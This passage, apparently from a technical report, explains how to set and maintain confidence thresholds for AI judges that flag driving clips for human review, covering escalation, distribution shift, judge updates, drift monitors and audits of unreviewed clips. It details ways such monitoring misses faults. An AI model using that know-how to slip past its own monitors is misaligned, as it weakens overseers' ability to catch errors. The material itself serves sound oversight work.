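| −1.0 | 0 | 1.4% | Pass |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.3% | Pass |
| 0 | 5 | 5.0% | Pass |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10.3% | Fail, so stop and use 0 |

The team must stop there even if a higher threshold would pass. The guarantee again depends on independent labels that resemble the new clips.

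*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this procedure to language models that judge text. A cheap model picks the better of two texts. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if none of the models is confident enough, the case gets no verdict and could go to a person. The researchers test confidence thresholds from the strictest down, requiring the accepted verdicts to agree with human preferences at a chosen rate.

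They compared this with simply choosing the threshold that met the target on the labelled examples. The task was to compare summaries, with 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement. They repeated it with 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the simple method reached the target in 47.5% of runs. The tested thresholds, applied to a chain of three models that have since been superseded, reached it in 90.8% of runs, in line with the 90% confidence the researchers had set. The chain still gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases, against 57.7% for the simple method.

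### Agreement guarantees and missed faults

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers the verdicts the system accepts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later method, searches the web when the judge is unsure and sends the remaining doubtful cases to people. It also limits errors among the cases the judge decides. For driving clips, such a guarantee can hold even if the judge misses many faults.

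The agreement guarantee is also far easier to obtain. A team could label 59 random unreviewed clips in about three hours, with an 89% chance that all of them would be sound. If they were, the team could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of unreviewed clips are faulty. But 5% of the 8,345 unreviewed clips is 417, four times the number of faults in the whole batch. To miss no more than five out of 100 faults, the team would need fewer than about 0.08% of unreviewed clips to be faulty. Before relying on a guarantee, a team should check whether its percentage refers to accepted verdicts or to faulty clips.

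### What 100 labels achieved for a text judge

Li and colleagues also measured how much choosing the threshold cautiously can help JEV-as-a-Judge, their system that sends JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 rather than to a person. They wanted the combined system to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

For each labelled pair of answers, they scored the combined system +1 if it was right and GPT-6 was wrong, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. One rule accepted a threshold if the mean score was at least −0.02. A stricter rule used a lower confidence bound, where s is the standard deviation of the scores:

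mean − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Both rules then chose the threshold that sent the fewest pairs to GPT-6. In 2,000 simulated draws of 96 labelled pairs, the first rule led to a loss of more than two points 44% of the time. The stricter rule cut this to 5.2%, and choosing separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it to 0.6%. With a single threshold, the stricter rule also raised the median share of pairs sent to GPT-6 from 6% to 32%.

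More labels did not fix the first rule, which still failed in half of the draws with 384 labelled pairs. With the stricter rule, more labels reduced the median share sent to GPT-6 to 13%, so their main benefit was a smaller workload, as in the running example.

The stricter rule makes no allowance for uncertainty when a labelled set contains no losses, because every score is 0 and the standard deviation is therefore 0 too. This happened with both thresholds the researchers chose for their live test, each from 100 labelled pairs. By the exact binomial calculation, no losses in 100 pairs is still consistent with a loss rate of almost 3%. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take 149 pairs without a loss.

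The live test covered 570 new pairs from two sets of questions on which JEV was weak. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of them. The combined system and GPT-6 were both right on 90.2%, but the system sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the cost. The test does not show that the stricter rule was necessary, because the simpler rule would also have stayed within the two-point limit. It would have chosen a threshold of 0.9 for both sets, sent 60% of pairs to GPT-6, and lost half a point of accuracy.

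JEV's confidence was less useful on some kinds of text. For pairs that tested whether an answer followed formatting instructions, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.57. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong 7.9% of the time if the worse answer was more elaborately written, and 1.5% of the time if the better answer was. On long answers with no reference text to check against, the AUC was 0.498, no better than chance, even though JEV's average confidence was 0.91.

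No number of labels can make such a score useful, but labels can show that nearly every case needs a second look. A driving judge might be similarly unreliable on faults that look smooth, such as a close pass without braking. A labelled set drawn mostly from hard-braking events would not reveal this problem.

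## Keeping the threshold valid when footage or judge changes

A threshold tested on labelled clips can be relied on to work as well in service only if the footage is similar to those clips, faults are as common and of the same kinds, and the judge itself has not changed. Any of these conditions can stop holding after the threshold is set.

### What each change does to the queue

The table applies one change at a time to the running example, with the threshold fixed at a raw score of 1.0. The sizes of the changes are invented. The last column gives the true chance that a clip scoring exactly 1.0 is faulty, which the team has calibrated to 1%.

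| Change | Example | Clips reviewed | Faults missed | Miss rate | Chance of a fault at a score of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,655 | 16 of 100 | 16% | 1% |
| Footage | In a new city, every score is 0.5 lower | 731 | 31 of 100 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Fault rate | A bad software release triples the faults | 1,791 | 48 of 300 | 16% | 3% |
| Kinds of fault | 20 faulty clips of a new kind score like sound ones | 1,655 | 33 of 120 | 27% | 1.2% |
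| Judge | After an update, every score is 0.5 higher | 3,148 | 7 of 100 | 7% | 0.4% |

The new city changes the workload, miss rate and calibration. The team could easily mistake the result for good news, because the queue is less than half as long and a larger share of it is faulty. In another city, scores might rise instead, which would overload the reviewers but reduce misses.

The bad release triples the number of faults. The judge detects faults as well as before, so its miss rate doesn't change, but the number of missed faults also triples. The review workload rises by only 8%. Correcting the scores for the new prevalence of faults restores their calibration.

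A new kind of fault is the hardest change to notice because the review workload stays the same. The Waymo cars that slowed for a school bus and then drove on may be an example. A judge tested on clips without school buses might classify this as merely cautious driving. That release probably broke two of the assumptions, since it also made such events more frequent.

### Footage from somewhere else

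Unfamiliar footage can destroy a judge's ranking of clips as well as shift its scores, and then no threshold will help. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained detectors of unusual events on one collection of surveillance video and tested them on another. The best method had an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance, whichever collection it was trained on. A collision detector in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reached at most 0.672 on simulated driving, after training on simulated collisions that left out one town.

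*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) reports a result that looks more encouraging, but it tested only clips that contained collisions. A model built to warn drivers from dashcam video still raised an alert on 88.9% of 2,211 simulated collisions filmed by fixed roadside cameras. A model that always raised an alert would have scored 100% on this test. From this result alone, a team could estimate roughly how many faults it would miss, but not how many clips people would have to review.

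A company can estimate how its threshold might perform in a new city by testing it across the cities where it already operates. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trains driving models on Chinese footage alone and tests them on footage from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries, with a separate test for moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic. A company in five cities could similarly set its threshold on labelled clips from four, measure the miss rate in the fifth, and repeat this for each city. If the miss rates ranged from 10% to 30%, the company would have little reason to expect exactly 16% in a sixth city.

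### Fewer frames at the same threshold

Footage also changes when a team gives its judge fewer frames to save computation. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (January 2026) tested this on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been superseded. The system withheld any answer whose stated confidence fell below a threshold. In the earlier test, with a threshold of 0.71 and up to 18 frames per video, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong. The next test kept the same threshold but used six frames per video.

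| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without a threshold | 70 of 296 (23.6%) | 80 of 292 (27.4%) |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Questions answered at a threshold of 0.71 | 191 of 300 (63.7%) | 161 of 300 (53.7%) |
| Wrong answers among those | 18 (9.4%) | 15 (9.3%) |
| Share of all wrong answers that got through | 26% | 19% |

When the model lost two-thirds of its frames, the error rate among accepted answers stayed the same, and a smaller share of the model's mistakes was accepted. If people had handled the withheld questions, their workload would have risen 28%, from 109 questions to 139. The study concludes that the control no longer works after this change because the model's median confidence did not move, but these results do not support that conclusion.

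The conclusion also depends on comparing confidence with the number of frames, but confidence should be compared with accuracy. Accuracy without a threshold fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean stated confidence fell by 3.2, which is close to what a well-calibrated model would do. The median did not show this drop because the model mostly states round numbers, and many answers tie at 0.9. The paper is also inconsistent, stating in one place that under such changes "the calibration no longer holds" and in another that "the problem is not that calibration breaks".

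Two of the detailed results justify some of the author's concern. On questions about what a video shows, rather than why or when something happens, errors among accepted answers rose from 6 of 81 to 11 of 81, while the other question types improved. These counts are small, but they show how a stable total can hide a decline in one group. Token probabilities also adjusted less well than stated confidence. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

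Six frames were enough for most of these questions, so the study shows little about how a judge behaves without the frames it needs. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They asked each question about a driving scene twice, once with the camera views and moments needed to answer it and once without, and let the models decline. Across 2,830 pairs, five open models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions without the evidence. On whether a road user was moving, one Qwen model was right 83% of the time with the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it in only 1% of pairs. Nguyen and colleagues then trained two models on such pairs, which cut each model's rate of unsupported answers to below 2%.

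If the rear camera's footage is missing, the judge will probably still return a score, and that score may look normal. A simple program can count the frames and cameras before the judge runs and send incomplete clips to human review.

### A new version of the judge

A supplier can replace the model behind a judge while the team's prompt and threshold stay the same. We have little evidence on how this affects video judges, but studies of text judges give reason for caution. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited five updates to models that mark essays and found that some made the marking harsher and the rest made it more lenient.

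*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Updating the model replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of that turnover was noise, since running one version twice also reorders proposals, but the updates added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points beyond the noise. A fleet operator that reviews its highest-scoring clips until reviewers' hours run out would therefore see a noticeably different queue after an update, even though the workload stayed the same.

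The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was the most damaging. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so any threshold would have sent either at least 93% or at most 7% of them to review. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls on items of known quality before a new judge goes into use:

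1. If more than half the scores are identical, or good and bad items score almost the same, do not use the new judge.
2. If the order changes more than it does when one version runs twice, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. If only the general level of the scores has moved, calibrate.

The exact limits were set after some of the data had been seen, then tried on new cases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the 48 test items crossed the cut-off, and the check recommended calibration. This small check identified the right kind of problem but understated its size. On a larger set, 33% of items crossed the cut-off, and calibration reduced this only to 19%.

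For a fleet, an updated judge is the easiest of the four changes to handle. The human labels on old clips remain valid, so the team can run the new judge on those clips and choose a new threshold without further human review. The team needs to keep the clips and leave the old judge running until this check is complete.

Rescoring the same clips can reveal an unannounced update to the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. These items never change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. If the scores hold steady while the review queue grows or shrinks, the driving or the footage has changed. In tests on text, this method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with a new model version, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had also disturbed the main monitor.

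Repeated checking creates its own false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week on a judge that never changes, has a 93% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new item, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams. The alternative is a running bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored clip multiplies it:

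new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (usual gap − observed gap)]

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the judge scores the clip. This version bets that scores have fallen, and a second version, with the sign reversed, bets that they have risen. If the judge has not changed, neither stake grows on average, and each has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. A team that raises an alarm when either stake reaches 40 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

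Each important kind of clip should have its own monitor. In Li's tests of the main monitor, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors detected it with the same labelling budget.

### Auditing the clips nobody reviewed

A fixed set of old clips can't be used to detect new kinds of fault. The review queue also leaves out the faulty clips that the judge misses, so if labels come only from that queue, every known faulty clip is one the judge caught, and its catch rate appears to be 100%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In medicine it is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983 on patients who receive a definitive test only if a doctor already suspects disease.

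*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an example of this damage in job postings labelled by an AI. About 95% of the postings the AI flagged deserved the flag, but an effect estimated from its labels came out nearly 40% too low, mainly because of postings it had failed to flag. Checking only the flagged postings would have missed those errors.

The remedy is an audit, in which people watch a random sample of the clips that the threshold left out. In the running example, a threshold of 1.0 leaves 8,345 clips unreviewed, about 16 of them faulty. That is 0.19%, so a sample of 500 contains no faults 39% of the time:

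0.9981⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A clean sample is weak reassurance. By the binomial bound, at 95% confidence, up to 0.6% of the unreviewed clips could still be faulty, or about 50 missed faults. Since the queue contained 84 faults, the miss rate could be as high as 37%. This assumes that the auditors notice every fault. If they catch 70%, a clean sample is consistent with about 70 missed faults, and auditors who see one faulty clip in 500 may well catch fewer than 70%.

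Lawyers audit unreviewed documents in the same way, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. For 8,345 clips, that margin is 167 clips, more than the total number of faults in the batch. A fleet operator therefore has to calculate the sample size from its own fault rate.

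Audits become more useful as they accumulate. Ten samples of 500 clips from ten batches would contain between nine and ten faults on average, or 19 if the number of missed faults had doubled. Raising an alarm at 15 faults would detect the doubling about 85% of the time and give a false alarm about 6% of the time. The ten audits would take 250 hours.

### Where to look for missed faults

Sampling clips just below the threshold finds more missed faults than a random audit for the same effort. The 1,493 clips that score between 0.5 and 1.0 contain about nine of the 16 missed faults. A sample of 500 from this range would find three on average, compared with about one from a random audit, and would find none only 5% of the time. This sampling is a good way to decide whether to lower the threshold. Here, the result would on average match the earlier calculation, in which lowering the threshold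 to 0.5 cost more than it saved.

But such a sample excludes the 6,852 clips that score below 0.5, which contain the other seven missed faults and any new kind of fault that the judge scores as good driving.

The weighted sampling used earlier to estimate a miss rate combines the two approaches. When *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) took 60 paragraphs from each of ten score ranges to test a text classifier, the spread of its recall estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared several such schemes. On a handwriting task with about 1% errors, 100 labels chosen partly by the classifier's uncertainty gave a mean squared error about nine times smaller than 100 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, choosing by uncertainty alone was slightly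 worse than choosing at random, because the scores predicted errors poorly. Dividing the cases into groups and sampling from every group made the combined method better than random there too.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to adjust the threshold automatically. In terms of fault scores, people review every clip at or above the threshold and a random share γ of those below it. With a target miss rate α and a step size η:

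- a fault found in the ordinary queue raises the threshold by η × α
- a fault found in the audit lowers it by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ

The second step is much larger because each fault found in the audit represents many that nobody saw. If the scores are ranks from 0 to 1, α is 10%, γ is 6% and η is 0.01, a fault in the queue raises the threshold by 0.001. A fault in the audit lowers it by 0.14, which adds about 1,400 clips per 10,000 to the queue.

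The method has a guarantee that holds however the footage or the judge changes, as long as the reviewers are always right:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / number of faults

With these settings, the limit after one batch of 100 faults is 117 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The limit falls to 10 points after about 12 batches. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Their safety tests used chatbot responses, of which 21% to 30% were errors. They also offer a version that works with rare errors, but it limits missed errors as a share of all items, not as a share of the errors.

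Outside signals, such as complaints, citations and crash reports, do not depend on the judge. An Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September 2025, and NHTSA opened its investigation the next month in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Straits Times reported that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, in addition to the 19 in Austin. One of the Austin cars stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

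Such reports can prove that a kind of fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because they depend on who was watching. Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than an audit of its own school bus clips would be. When a report arrives, the team should look up the clip's fault score. If the score was below the threshold, the team has a confirmed miss and can search for similar clips.

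### When to set the threshold again

The signs of change can serve as triggers. The limits below apply only to the running example, and each team would have to work out its own.

| Trigger | Limit in the running example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A planned change of city, camera, frame count, prompt or judge | Any | Test the threshold on labelled clips before the change |
| Scores on the fixed clips move | A stake reaches 40 | Calibrate, rescore or withdraw the judge |
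| The queue grows or shrinks | More than 110 clips above or below 1,655 | Check which cities, cars or software releases account for it |
| Audits find too many faults | 15 in ten samples of 500 | Label new clips and choose the threshold again |
| An outside report concerns a clip below the threshold | One clip | Search for similar clips and review them |

The limit of 110 clips is three standard deviations if clips are independent, but a wet week or one faulty camera can affect many clips at once. A team should therefore base the limit on how much its queue normally varies. The bad release in the first table would exceed the limit, with 136 extra clips, but the new kind of fault would never set off this trigger.

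A new city or a new kind of fault requires new labels, and faults may continue to go unseen while the team collects those labels. In a new city, the team could start by reviewing every clip. If 1% of clips are faulty, the first 5,900 would include about 59 faulty ones, enough to set a threshold there. For a new kind of fault, a temporary rule can send clips to a person regardless of the judge's score, for example every clip in which the car's other sensors detected a school bus.
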